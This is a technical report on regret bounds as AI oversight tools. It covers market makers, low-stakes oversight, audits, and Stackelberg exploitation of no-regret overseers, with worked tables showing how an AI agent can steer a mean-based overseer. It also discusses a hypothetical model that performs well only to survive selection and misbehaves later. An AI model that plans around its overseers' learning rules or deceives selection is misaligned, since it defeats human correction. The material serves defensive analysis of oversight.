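Multiplicative weights has almost the same formula as the logarithmic market maker. The market maker's price for outcome i is proportional to exp(qᵢ/b), where qᵢ is the number of shares sold. The learner's probability for adviser i is proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is that adviser's total loss. Chen and Vaughan turn one into the other by treating each loss as a trade. When adviser i has a loss of ℓ, an imaginary trader sells εℓ shares in outcome i back to the market maker, which lowers the price of outcome i.

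| Market maker | Learner |
|---|---|
| Outcome i | Adviser i |
| Price of outcome i | Probability of following adviser i |
| Trader sells εℓ shares in outcome i | Adviser i suffers a loss of ℓ |
| Liquidity parameter b | Learning rate η = ε/b |
| Maximum loss b ln N | The term (ln N)/η in the regret bound |

A deep market, with a large b, therefore corresponds to a slow learner. In both cases it takes a lot of evidence to change the numbers.

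The correspondence extends to other cost functions. Chen and Vaughan proved that any cost-function market whose maximum loss is B gives a learner with regret of at most √(2BφT), where φ limits how fast prices can move. In the imaginary market, the market maker's payout minus its takings can never exceed B. The payout on the best adviser's shares is −εL\*. The takings are close to −εL, but there is a small error in every round. A market maker raises or lowers its price while it fills an order, whereas the learner must fix its probabilities before it sees the losses, as if it had filled the whole order at the opening price. This costs at most ε²φ/2 a round. Hence

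L − L\* ≤ B/ε + εφT/2,

and the best choice of ε gives √(2BφT). For the logarithmic market, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). That is 303 in the company's example. The general argument is looser than the one designed for multiplicative weights.

Chen and Vaughan also show that each cost function corresponds to a learner. That learner picks the probabilities that minimise its advisers' past losses plus a multiple of R, the function that determines the market maker's maximum loss. The R term stops the learner from putting all the probability on the adviser with the best record so far, the mistake that made the method of following the best record fail.

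Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, had already argued in the other direction, deriving the b ln n limit on losses from a regret bound. They divide every order into slices of at most ε shares. The number of slices grows like 1/ε, but the error in each shrinks like ε², so the total error goes to zero as the slices get smaller, leaving only b ln n.

For a designer, this error is the main difference between the two guarantees. The market maker charges traders for the price movements they cause, so its maximum loss doesn't depend on the number of trades. The learner can't charge anyone, and the small loss from committing first recurs in every round. Even with the best learning rate, the total grows in proportion to √T over T rounds.

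| Decisions | Maximum expected regret with ten advisers | Per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 107 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.1% |

This will reassure a designer who can tolerate a small rate of extra mistakes, but it is little help if the total number of extra mistakes cannot exceed 100, however long the system runs.

### The low-stakes argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed using such bounds to oversee AI systems. He calls a setting *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long time counts. This requires, among other things, that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources before people can collect more data and retrain them.

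The formal version compares an AI system with an aligned model, one that acts as its overseers would want. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output y at step t and makes aligned decisions from then on. The most value that one decision can lose is ρ, the largest possible difference in Uₜ between any two outputs. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before its overseers can retrain it on the results of an earlier one. The goal is for the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with the aligned model, to be O(ρk√T), or at most a constant times ρk√T.

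Christiano starts with a history in which every decision is aligned and replaces those decisions, one at a time, with the ones the system actually made. The replacement at step t lowers the value by Uₜ(y\*) − Uₜ(y), where y\* is the aligned output and y the actual one. Since Uₜ already assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, the value left after one replacement is the starting value for the next. The intermediate values therefore cancel, much as the intermediate prices did for the market maker, and the total shortfall equals the sum of these reductions. If the overseers can score each output by Uₜ, this sum is an ordinary regret. An online learning algorithm then keeps it to the order of ρ√T, and the delay adds the factor k.

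If the argument works, overseers don't have to anticipate every strange input. When conditions change, the system may do badly until retraining corrects it, but it does little harm in the meantime because little is at stake in each decision. The remaining difficulty is scoring outputs correctly.

Suppose the payments company first releases each change to so few customers that no decision can cost more than $2,000. Over 10,000 decisions, if 95% of the changes are sound and worth $2,000 each, the sound changes are worth $19 million in total. The table sets the unknown constant in O(ρk√T) to 1.

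| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Decisions before retraining (k) | ρk√T | Share of the $19 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1 | $200,000 | 1% |
| $2,000 | 5 | $1 million | 5% |
| $2,000 | 430 | $86 million | 453% |
| $5 million | 1 | $500 million | 2,632% |

The third row is closest to the company's real position, because the company makes about 430 decisions in the thirty days it waits for a result. The bound in that row is useless because it is larger than everything at stake. The bound is also useless in the last row, where one change can expose customer records.

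The delay's factor of k can be reduced to √k, at least for learning from expert advice. The company could run k copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets the result of its last decision before making its next one. Each copy then makes T/k decisions, and their combined regret is at most k√((T/k) ln N / 2) = √(kT ln N / 2). In the third row, this would lower the bound from $86 million to about $4.1 million, or 22% of the total, which is still a large loss but a meaningful limit.

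### What the argument assumes

The low-stakes argument relies on correct scores. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute Uₜ, because some consequences take years to appear, and settles for a weaker claim about what overseers can reasonably expect at the time. A small ρ also doesn't make a situation safe when the scores are wrong. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in thousands of tiny steps. Things could still go badly there if people couldn't understand the steps, because they would reward harmful steps along with the rest.

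The proof also needs convex losses. A loss function is convex if averaging two settings of a model never gives a larger loss than the average of their two losses. Neural network losses aren't convex. Learning from expert advice avoids this requirement by choosing an adviser at random, which makes the expected loss a weighted average of the advisers' losses, however each adviser works internally. A developer could therefore treat a thousand trained networks as advisers and keep the full guarantee, but only relative to the best of those thousand.

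For a single network in continual training, Christiano offers a substitute for convexity. Even if training can't find the best possible network, the developer may still hope to do nearly as well as the best network that training can find. An alignment method must already explain why an aligned network is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano considers this argument heuristic and says that evidence against it would change his mind. It is plausible, but unlike the theorem, it doesn't give the designer a strict guarantee.

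Retraining must also continue for as long as the system is in use. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano gives the example of a system that trains for a month and is then deployed without further training. If real cases differ from the training data, the system may make the same mistake indefinitely. A regret bound covers only the decisions from which the learner gets feedback and keeps learning.

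### Audits and hidden errors

Overseers rarely have time to check every decision. If they audit a random 1%, each bad decision has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, so the system makes on average 99 bad decisions of a given kind before an audit catches one. A theorem that allows ten caught mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

For the company's ten advisers, 1% audits would provide feedback on about 100 of the 10,000 decisions. Multiplicative weights limits the regret on those 100 to about 10.7. If nobody can predict which decisions the company will audit, each audited mistake represents 100 mistakes overall, so the total regret is at most 1,073, ten times the bound with full feedback. In general, auditing a fraction a of decisions multiplies the bound by 1/√a, so the company would have to audit four times as many decisions to halve it.

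Random checks do much worse when an answer depends on many smaller ones. In Christiano's example, an AI system must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The overseer can't count them, but can ask the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000 and reward the original answer if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the halves at random, divides it again, and continues for about 13 steps until the question is whether a single number is prime, which a person can check by hand.

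Suppose the system's only error is to believe that 1 is prime. There are 1,007 primes in the range, so the right answer is "odd", but the system answers "even". All its answers in the chain agree with each other, because the same error affects every range that includes 1. The overseer discovers the error only if the random path ends at the number 1, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening. On average, the system will give 8,000 wrong answers before the overseer corrects it, which would take more than a year and a half at 100 questions a week.

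The mistake bound still holds in this example. It counts occasions on which the learner receives a lower reward than it could have, and there are none for nearly 8,000 questions. The overseer's losses are wrong final answers, which the bound doesn't count. Christiano concludes that an overseer needs a way to direct checks to the cases most likely to hold surprises. More random audits would help only in proportion to their number, and the critical case may be one in millions.

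### When the errors fall

A limit on total mistakes does not restrict when they happen. Suppose one of the company's advisers makes no errors for 99 weeks, while the other nine are wrong about 10% of the time. By then the company almost always follows the flawless adviser. In week 100, after a faulty update, that adviser starts to get every change wrong. It has made about 990 fewer errors than each of the others, and this lead shrinks by only 0.9 errors per change, so the company will make more than 1,000 wrong decisions over about 11 weeks before it switches. Its regret is still close to zero, because by then every other adviser has made about as many errors in total.

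The problem arises partly because the benchmark is each adviser's performance over the whole record. Orabona also covers algorithms that keep regret low over every stretch of time, not only over the full run. Such an algorithm would stop following the failing adviser much sooner. It would still need some bad decisions to learn from, and the theorem would still not specify when they would occur.

The same difficulty affects testing, because developers can't count on training to use up the permitted mistakes. If a system has made only 7 of a possible 107 extra mistakes by the end of training, the bound allows the other 100 in its first week of real use. Christiano agrees that developers can't realistically find every mistake in advance, because they would need to test the system on every input that might cause one.

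Christiano replies that an average guarantee is enough for some jobs. Suppose an AI system searches another model for dangerous flaws and misses them in 10% of its searches. The overseer can repeat the search many times, and the misses don't mean that the other model is dangerous 10% of the time. Even if the bound allowed 1,000 failures in a row, the overseer could run the search 1,001 times, which might be a tiny part of the training effort. This works for tasks that an overseer can easily repeat before anything depends on the result, but not for decisions that take effect at once. Christiano also accepts that new kinds of error may appear after deployment and need fresh human feedback, which people may provide slowly compared with how fast AI systems act.

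Errors might also come at the worst moment. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano imagines a training process that selects a model for performing well, when the model performs well only to survive selection. Such a model might behave differently once its survival no longer depended on its performance. Christiano calls this scenario outlandish and doesn't claim that it will happen. Each time the model misbehaved, it would lose ground to an honest competitor, provided that selection continued and the honest competitor was among the candidates. This would limit the number of failures, but the model would choose when they happened.

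Arbital lists three possible responses: give up supervised learning, understand it well enough to control when errors occur, or build systems that can withstand a few errors at the worst possible times. Christiano prefers the third because he considers it the least demanding. This approach requires that the overseers can still correct the system after each error. If one error could cause irreversible harm, ρ would be as large as everything at stake, and the bound would not exclude even a total loss.

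## Agents that plan around the learning rule

A regret bound holds even when an opponent chooses the losses, so it holds against an AI agent that studies an overseer's learning rule and plans around it. But the bound may give the overseer little protection against such an agent. Regret compares the overseer with the best fixed choice on the events that actually occurred. If the agent reacts to what the overseer does, a different choice would have produced different events.

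### Regret when the opponent reacts

Suppose the payments company gives each software change either a light or a strict review, and its coding agents work carefully on a change only if the previous change got a strict review. The table shows the company's loss on each change, from 0 to 1.

| Previous review | Light review now | Strict review now |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.2 |

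At the moment of choosing, a light review always loses 0.1 less than a strict one, because strict reviews take up staff time. Multiplicative weights therefore drifts towards light reviews, and after about 2,000 changes it picks them 99% of the time. If we ignore the first change, a company that always reviews lightly loses 8,000 over 10,000 changes. Its regret is zero, because it would have lost 9,000 with strict reviews on the same history. But if it had always reviewed strictly, the agents would have taken care throughout, and it would have lost only 2,000.

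Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. If the learner's actual choices are X₁, …, X_T, then

regret = Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

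For a learner that chooses at random, both definitions use expected losses. The two agree if the opponent ignores the learner's past choices. In the review example, regret is zero and policy regret is 6,000. A learner can lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. If the opponent always responds to a particular action by giving every option a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action stops accumulating regret while its losses grow.

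### What a learner can guarantee

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that for every bandit algorithm (one that receives only the loss of the action it took), some adaptive opponent makes policy regret grow in proportion to T.

The proof uses only the learner's first move. With ten advisers, there must be at least one that the company follows first with probability 1/10 or more. The opponent picks such an adviser and sets every loss to zero in the first round. If the company followed that adviser first, every choice loses 1 in each later round, and otherwise every choice loses nothing. Over 10,000 rounds, the company's expected loss is at least about 1,000, while following any other adviser throughout would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero because all choices have the same loss within each round. The company makes its first choice before it has seen any losses, so better feedback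 would not help.

A positive result is possible if the opponent has a limited memory. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner can then divide the rounds into batches of τ, repeat one action throughout each batch, and feed the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier choices, and they distort the comparison by at most m. If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, and τ is larger than m,

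policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the distortion but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With the best batch length, the policy regret of EXP3, a bandit version of multiplicative weights, grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, a 2018 paper by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, reports a later proof that no bandit algorithm can achieve a better rate.

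In the review example, m is 1. With batches of 16 changes, the formula limits policy regret to about 1,890 over 10,000 changes, well below the 6,000 lost with light reviews. The company would have to give 16 strict reviews in a row often enough to see the agents improve. If the agents reacted to the past 100 reviews (one week's work), the best bound from the formula would be about 9,000, which is nearly everything at stake. An AI system that can read the full log of past reviews may have no useful limit on its memory.

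An overseer also can't always minimise both ordinary regret and policy regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues describe a game that pays the learner 1/2 for repeating an action it has just played twice and 1 for switching to another. If its last two actions differ, the learner gets nothing. Repeating one action forever earns 1/2 a round, which is the best long-run result, but ordinary regret is high because a single switch in any round would have paid 1. The learner can keep ordinary regret low only by earning almost nothing, so that there is little to regret, and its policy regret is then high.

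The conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3, whose behaviour changes little when the last few moves change. This is reassuring when two learning systems meet, but an agent that plans ahead has no reason to use such an algorithm.

### Exploiting a no-regret overseer

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a learner and an *optimiser*, a player that knows the game and plans its moves over all T rounds. In this report, the overseer is the learner and the AI system is the optimiser.

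Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, V, which is the most the AI could earn per round if it committed to a strategy first and the overseer then gave its best response. The strategy may be a random mixture of actions, such as playing one action 70% of the time and another 30%. The AI can secure almost V per round against a no-regret overseer by playing its best such strategy every round, since the overseer will learn the best response to a mixture that never changes. This requires only that the overseer has no redundant action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.

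The AI may also be able to earn more than V. In Deng and colleagues' example, the AI has two actions and the overseer has three. Each cell gives the AI's payoff, then the overseer's, with a small parameter set to 0.1.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The AI wants the overseer to play Right while it plays Down. But if the AI commits to Down more than half the time, the overseer's best response is Middle, which gives the AI a payoff of -2. If the AI plays Down half the time or less, Right gives it at most 0 on average, and Left always gives it 0.

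Against a learning overseer, the AI can instead play Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000. Suppose for simplicity that the overseer always picks the action with the best total so far.

| Rounds | AI plays | Overseer plays | Totals at the end: Left, Middle, Right | AI earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Down | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Down | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

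Middle does so badly in the first half that its record takes the whole second half to recover. During those 4,500 rounds the overseer keeps choosing Right, although Middle would have been better in every one, and the AI earns 0.9 a round instead of 0. If the overseer uses multiplicative weights with the learning rate that minimises its regret bound, it switches more gradually, and the AI earns about 7,850, still far above the Stackelberg value.

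The AI doesn't need to know the exact algorithm, because the same plan works against any *mean-based* learner, one that rarely plays an action whose past total payoff is well below another's. Multiplicative weights, EXP3 and several other standard methods are mean-based. They all still meet their regret guarantees here. In the simplified version, the overseer's total payoff is 0, the same as it would get by always playing Middle or always playing Right.

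### Swap regret

A stricter standard, *swap regret*, captures the overseer's mistake. It compares a learner with the best rule of the form "whenever you played this action, play that one instead". In the example, the rule "play Middle whenever you played Right" would have earned the overseer 4,500, so the overseer's swap regret is 4,500 even though its ordinary regret is zero.

A *no-swap-regret* learner keeps this quantity sublinear in T. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that such a learner avoids the trap because it keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record that excludes the 5,000 bad rounds for Middle, so Middle immediately looks better. Blum and Mansour (2007) showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

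Deng and colleagues proved that, against a no-swap-regret overseer, the AI can't earn more than VT plus a sublinear amount in any fixed game. The argument groups the rounds by the overseer's action. In the rounds where the overseer played Right, the AI played some mixture of its actions. Low swap regret means that Right was close to the best response to that mixture, because otherwise the overseer would have gained by swapping Right for another action. The AI's average payoff in those rounds is therefore close to one it could have earned by committing to that mixture, which is at most V. The same is true for Left and Middle, so the AI's average payoff over all rounds can't be much more than V.

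An overseer with only two actions gets this protection from any no-regret algorithm, because its swap regret is at most the sum of two ordinary regrets. If the company can only approve or reject a change, and the game is the same every time, it can safely use multiplicative weights. A third option, such as sending the change to a human reviewer, can make the company exploitable.

The protection may take a long time to arrive. In an example from Hartline, the AI earns 1 when it plays Up and the overseer plays Left, and 0 otherwise. When the AI plays Up, the overseer prefers Right by only a tiny amount ε. The AI's Stackelberg value is 0, but an overseer with average swap regret r, where r is at most ε, may let the AI earn r/ε per round. The overseer is slow to correct a mistake that barely reduces its own payoff, even if the mistake is worth a lot to the AI. With ε = 0.01, the AI can earn 5,000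 over 10,000 rounds while the overseer's total swap regret is only 50.

A learner must have no swap regret to limit an optimiser to about its Stackelberg value in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimiser can earn at least R/2 more than its Stackelberg value. The choice among no-swap-regret algorithms matters much less, because they are all strategically equivalent up to sublinear terms, according to *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024).

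These results assume that the overseer knows what kind of game it is playing and that each round has a single move. An adviser that has private information or acts in several steps needs a different analysis. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines a variant called profile swap regret for such games. Keeping this regret sublinear is necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from beating its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that limits the opponent's total extra gain to the order of √T.

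### A cap on the agent's gain

All of these theorems limit what the AI earns. That is equivalent to limiting what the overseer loses only in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same number. There, any no-regret overseer is fully protected, because the AI can't gain more than VT plus a sublinear amount and the overseer gets the rest.

In other games, the cap may do little for the overseer. In the three-action game, the overseer earns 0 under both the AI's two-phase plan and the Stackelberg outcome, so preventing the exploitation lowers the AI's payoff by 9,000 without raising the overseer's. The cap can also miss serious harm. In the case of the leaking software change, it would have affected only the adviser's extra $10.

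A stronger regret guarantee can make the player that has it worse off. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) presents games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent never does better by having no swap regret than by having only no ordinary regret, and sometimes does worse. It also shows that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one action for each player, where neither gains by switching alone), at least one of two no-swap-regret learners could earn substantially more by committing to its own Stackelberg strategy. An overseer that knows the AI's payoffs might therefore do better to announce a fixed policy than to keep learning. If it knows those payoffs only roughly, it could design its learning algorithm for the range of agents it expects, an approach that *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) develops.

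### How hard it is to plan an exploit

A mean-based overseer's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals, so Deng and colleagues describe the AI's task as steering those totals along the most profitable path. They left open how to compute that path.

Finding the best strategy against a learning rule can be easy in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives an efficient method for doing this against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. The AI plays one fixed mixture of actions throughout. If the overseer has m actions and learning rate η, the AI's gain above the value of the game is at most (ln m)/η, an expression that also appears in the ordinary regret bound.

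Planning is much harder in general games. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for planning against multiplicative weights falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round on some games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem remains hard even if the optimiser may randomise in every round and is compared only with plans that don't randomise.

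These hardness results should give an overseer little reassurance, because the hard games are specially constructed and grow with the number of rounds. The theorems also show only that an AI can't always find a nearly optimal plan, so it may still find profitable ones. The two-phase plan above requires almost no computation. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also cite an earlier result on repeated auctions, in which a seller extracts almost the entire value of the trade from a mean-based buyer.

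### Learning to write contracts

Recent research on repeated contracts studies a designer who must learn what to pay. In each round the designer offers payments that depend on the outcome, then sees the outcome but not the agent's action. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that with m possible outcomes, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows like T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, taking the unknown constants to be 1, that rate gives regret of 464 for two outcomes, 2,154 for five and 4,329 for ten. A contract that distinguishes more outcomes can be better once the designer has found the right payments, but finding them takes much longer.

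The designer can avoid this by considering only simpler contracts. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that for linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the result, regret grows like T^(2/3) regardless of the number of outcomes, though it is measured only against the best linear contract. Poiani and Bernasconi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study agents with two possible actions who differ only in their cost of effort. Regret again grows like T^(2/3) if an adversary chooses those costs, but improves to √T if the designer faces a single agent with a fixed, hidden cost.

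In Ai and colleagues' model, the agent gives its best response to the payments on offer. A far-sighted agent might do better by working badly under low-paying contracts at first, so that the designer learns to offer more. *Learning to Lead* (2025) addresses this by delaying the designer's responses. An agent that discounts the future then gains little from misleading the designer, because the reward comes much later. If the agent values each round at 90% of the one before, a delay of 50 rounds reduces the reward to about 0.5% of its value. At 99.9%, the same reduction takes about 5,300 rounds. Longer delays also slow the designer's learning, and no delay is long enough if an AI system doesn't discount the future at all.

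In *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024) prove a form of policy regret guarantee against far-sighted agents that compete for work. The designer chooses among the agents with a *monotone* bandit algorithm, under which a better result in one round never lowers an agent's chance of being chosen later. Agents then have a reason to work at least as hard as they would under a guaranteed contract. The designer therefore does nearly as well as if it had given the best agent a contract for all T rounds, even accounting for how that agent would have behaved under that contract.

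Collina and colleagues also extend the result to agents with limited liability. The designer keeps a running balance for each agent and settles it at the end, forgiving anything the agent owes. Forgiving debt would normally distort incentives, but if the selection algorithm also has low swap regret, no agent can end up deeply in debt, so the designer forgives little. The guarantee relies on the assumption that the agents play an equilibrium in which no agent's effort depends on what the others did earlier, which excludes collusion and threats.

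### A guarantee that survives collusion

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proves a guarantee that does account for collusion. In the motivating example, N users can do each other favours. In each round, two of them, say Alice and Bob, are picked at random, and Alice can take a loss of 1 to give Bob an expected benefit of 1 + ε. Everyone gains in the long run if they all do favours, but a user who accepts favours without returning them gains more.

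Cheating is hard to detect because a favour may fail. Bob's actual benefit is either 0 or a larger amount ρ. If Bob reports receiving nothing, other users can't tell whether the favour failed, whether Alice never did it, or whether Bob is lying.

Call the users who follow the protocol honest. Their benchmark is the total they would have earned by always dealing with each other and never with anyone else. Christiano's protocol guarantees that after T rounds, the honest users' expected total is at least

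benchmark − O(ρ(NT²)^(1/3)),

however many dishonest users there are and however they coordinate. The guarantee covers every possible group of honest users at once, so nobody has to identify them in advance. It requires that users can make payments to each other, or that only one side of each interaction has anything at stake, or that honest partners expect equal benefits, as they do in the favour example if their opportunities are balanced.

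The protocol keeps a table of the probability that each pair of users will interact, initially 1 for every pair. After each round, an online learning algorithm proposes small changes that join some users and separate others. If the honest users were doing much worse than their benchmark, joining them to each other and cutting them off from everyone else would be a clear improvement. The learning algorithm's regret bound limits how many such improvements the algorithm can miss. For favours, the protocol also keeps an internal currency that records who owes whom. Borrowing becomes increasingly expensive for a user who runs up a large debt, and the protocol gives that user's gains less weight when it updates the table.

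This benchmark avoids the problem with ordinary regret. It includes only dealings among honest users, so outsiders' reactions don't affect it as long as outsiders can't change what those dealings would have been worth.

With k rounds per user, T equals kN and the loss term is of order ρNk^(2/3). If a fraction α of the users are honest, the average honest user loses at most a constant times ρk^(2/3)/α, regardless of N. Each honest user's share of the benchmark is αεk, which grows faster with k. Suppose half the users are honest, ε is 0.5, ρ is 3 and the unknown constant is 1. The guaranteed payoff then becomes positive after about 14,000 rounds per user. If only a tenth of the users are honest, this takes more than 200 million rounds per user.

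Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss below the order of ρ√(NT), because honest users need at least that many bad interactions to identify the dishonest ones statistically. With the same figures and a constant of 1, this lower bound would allow a positive payoff after about 600 rounds per user, so a better protocol might need fewer than 14,000.

The guarantee depends on verified identities. The permitted loss grows with N, at a rate of order ρk^(2/3) for each dishonest user, so an operator who can register a thousand accounts can do a thousand times as much damage. In the market maker, though, extra accounts gained a trader nothing. Christiano assumes that users can prove who they are, broadcast messages and see a shared source of random numbers. He notes that digital signatures and coin-flipping protocols, or a trusted central party, could provide these. For AI agents,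 somebody must also control how many identities one operator, or one model running in many copies, can obtain, because valid signatures alone are not enough.

The protocol also does not make users honest. Christiano acknowledges that honest users may be able to gain by departing from it. The theorem protects whichever group follows the protocol, so a designer who wants AI agents to be in that group must give them some other reason to follow it.

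## Paying for advice that changes what happens

A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy only if the forecast does not affect the event. But the payments company buys forecasts to act on them. If an adviser's forecasts determine which changes ship, they also determine which forecasts the company will check, and the adviser can use that influence to raise its pay.

### Decision markets

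Suppose the company has two fixes for the same fault, A and B, and can ship only one. It can use a *decision market*, which Hanson proposed in 1999, and open a separate market on each fix. Traders in the first market forecast the chance that A will run cleanly if the company ships it, and traders in the second do the same for B. When trading ends, the company ships the fix with the higher price and settles that market thirty days later. It cancels every bet in the other market, because nobody will learn how the other fix would have done.

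Both markets use the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000. The prices are 0.79 for A and 0.30 for B, and the last adviser to trade knows the true chances are 0.80 and 0.70.

| What the adviser does | Final prices (A, B) | Company ships | Adviser's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.80, 0.70 | A | $0.30 |
| Talks A down | 0.60, 0.70 | B | $339 |

An honest adviser earns almost nothing because the price of A was already nearly right. The adviser's valuable knowledge is about B, but the company cancels the bet on B. If the adviser pushes A down to 0.60, the company ships B, and the adviser expects to earn 1,000 × [0.7 ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.70)], or $339. The adviser loses nothing on the false bet against A, because the company cancels it.

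The limit on payments still holds under this sabotage, because only one market pays out and it can't cost the company more than $693. But the company has shipped a fix with a 30% chance of an incident when it could have shipped one with a 20% chance.

The adviser in this example favours the option whose price was most wrong. A lone forecaster with no earlier price to correct instead favours whatever is easiest to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a highway where traffic jams are hard to foresee. A forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there, which sends every driver down a quieter road. The highway forecast is then never tested, and the forecaster gets a good score for predicting the traffic on the quieter road.

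### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a way to remove the incentive to lie. The designer gives every option k some positive probability dₖ, draws one at random, and divides the payments in that option's market by dₖ. If Eₖ is what the adviser would expect to earn from its report in an ordinary market on option k, its expected payment is

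Σₖ dₖ × (Eₖ/dₖ) = Σₖ Eₖ.

Because the probabilities cancel, the adviser expects the same payment as if the company could try every option and settle every market, so it has nothing to gain by influencing the choice. A later version of the work, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), compares the designer to a teaching assistant with time to mark only one exam question per student. Students will study everything if every question has a chance of being marked and the rarely marked ones count for proportionally more.

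Suppose the company ships the fix with the higher price 99% of the time and the other fix 1% of the time. After an honest report, it will probably ship A. If it draws B, it multiplies the payments by 100, and the adviser gains $84,730 if B runs cleanly or loses the same amount if it doesn't. The B market is still worth $339 to the adviser on average. Pushing A's price down to 0.60 now costs the adviser $91 on average, so the adviser earns $248 by lying and $339 by being honest.

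A payment formula needs the random draw to make honesty about every option strictly best. Without the draw, two advisers who disagree only about an option that the company will never choose would expect the same payment from any given report. The same report would then be best for both, even though their honest reports differ. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception for agents who report at the same time without seeing each other's reports. Each agent is then unsure which option the combined reports will select, and this uncertainty can replace the random draw.

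This repair can greatly increase the company's worst-case loss. In a market that opens at 0.5, the company could lose $693 under the ordinary rule. If it has a 1% chance of drawing that market's option and does draw it, it could lose 100 times as much, about $69,300. Chen and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of drawing some option can be arbitrarily close to zero. The expected payment over the draw is still at most $693 for each market, or $1,386 for two.

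A designer with a fixed budget can calculate the smallest probability it can assign to each option. With $10,000 and b = 1,000, each option needs a chance of at least 693/10,000, or 6.9%, so the company could compare at most 14 options. It could also keep the chance at 1% and restore the old ceiling of $693 by cutting b to 10. The adviser's expected profit from an honest report would then fall from $339 to $3.39, which may not cover the work of gathering the information.

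The company must also sometimes ship a fix that it believes is worse. A 1% chance of shipping B instead of A adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of an incident. But if one option would expose customer records and cost the company $5 million, a 1% chance of choosing it costs $50,000 on average. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to follow the random draw is hard to believe, because a manager who has just learned which of two developers is faster will want to hire the faster one. Advisers who expect the company to ignore an unwelcome draw have the same reason to lie as in the original decision market.

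### Deposits and recommendations

Dividing by a small probability multiplies the adviser's possible losses as well as its gains. The adviser in the example must be able to pay $84,730 on a bet with an expected profit of $339. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) examines a version that avoids such large losses for the adviser by selling shares for cash. If the company draws B at a 1% chance and B runs cleanly, a share in "B runs cleanly" pays $100 instead of $1. The buyer gets no refund if the company draws A. Buyers can lose only what they paid, but the company's loss no longer has a limit. Someone could buy 10,000 of these shares for about $9,300, with the price starting at 0.5. If the company then drew B and it ran cleanly, the company would owe $1 million.

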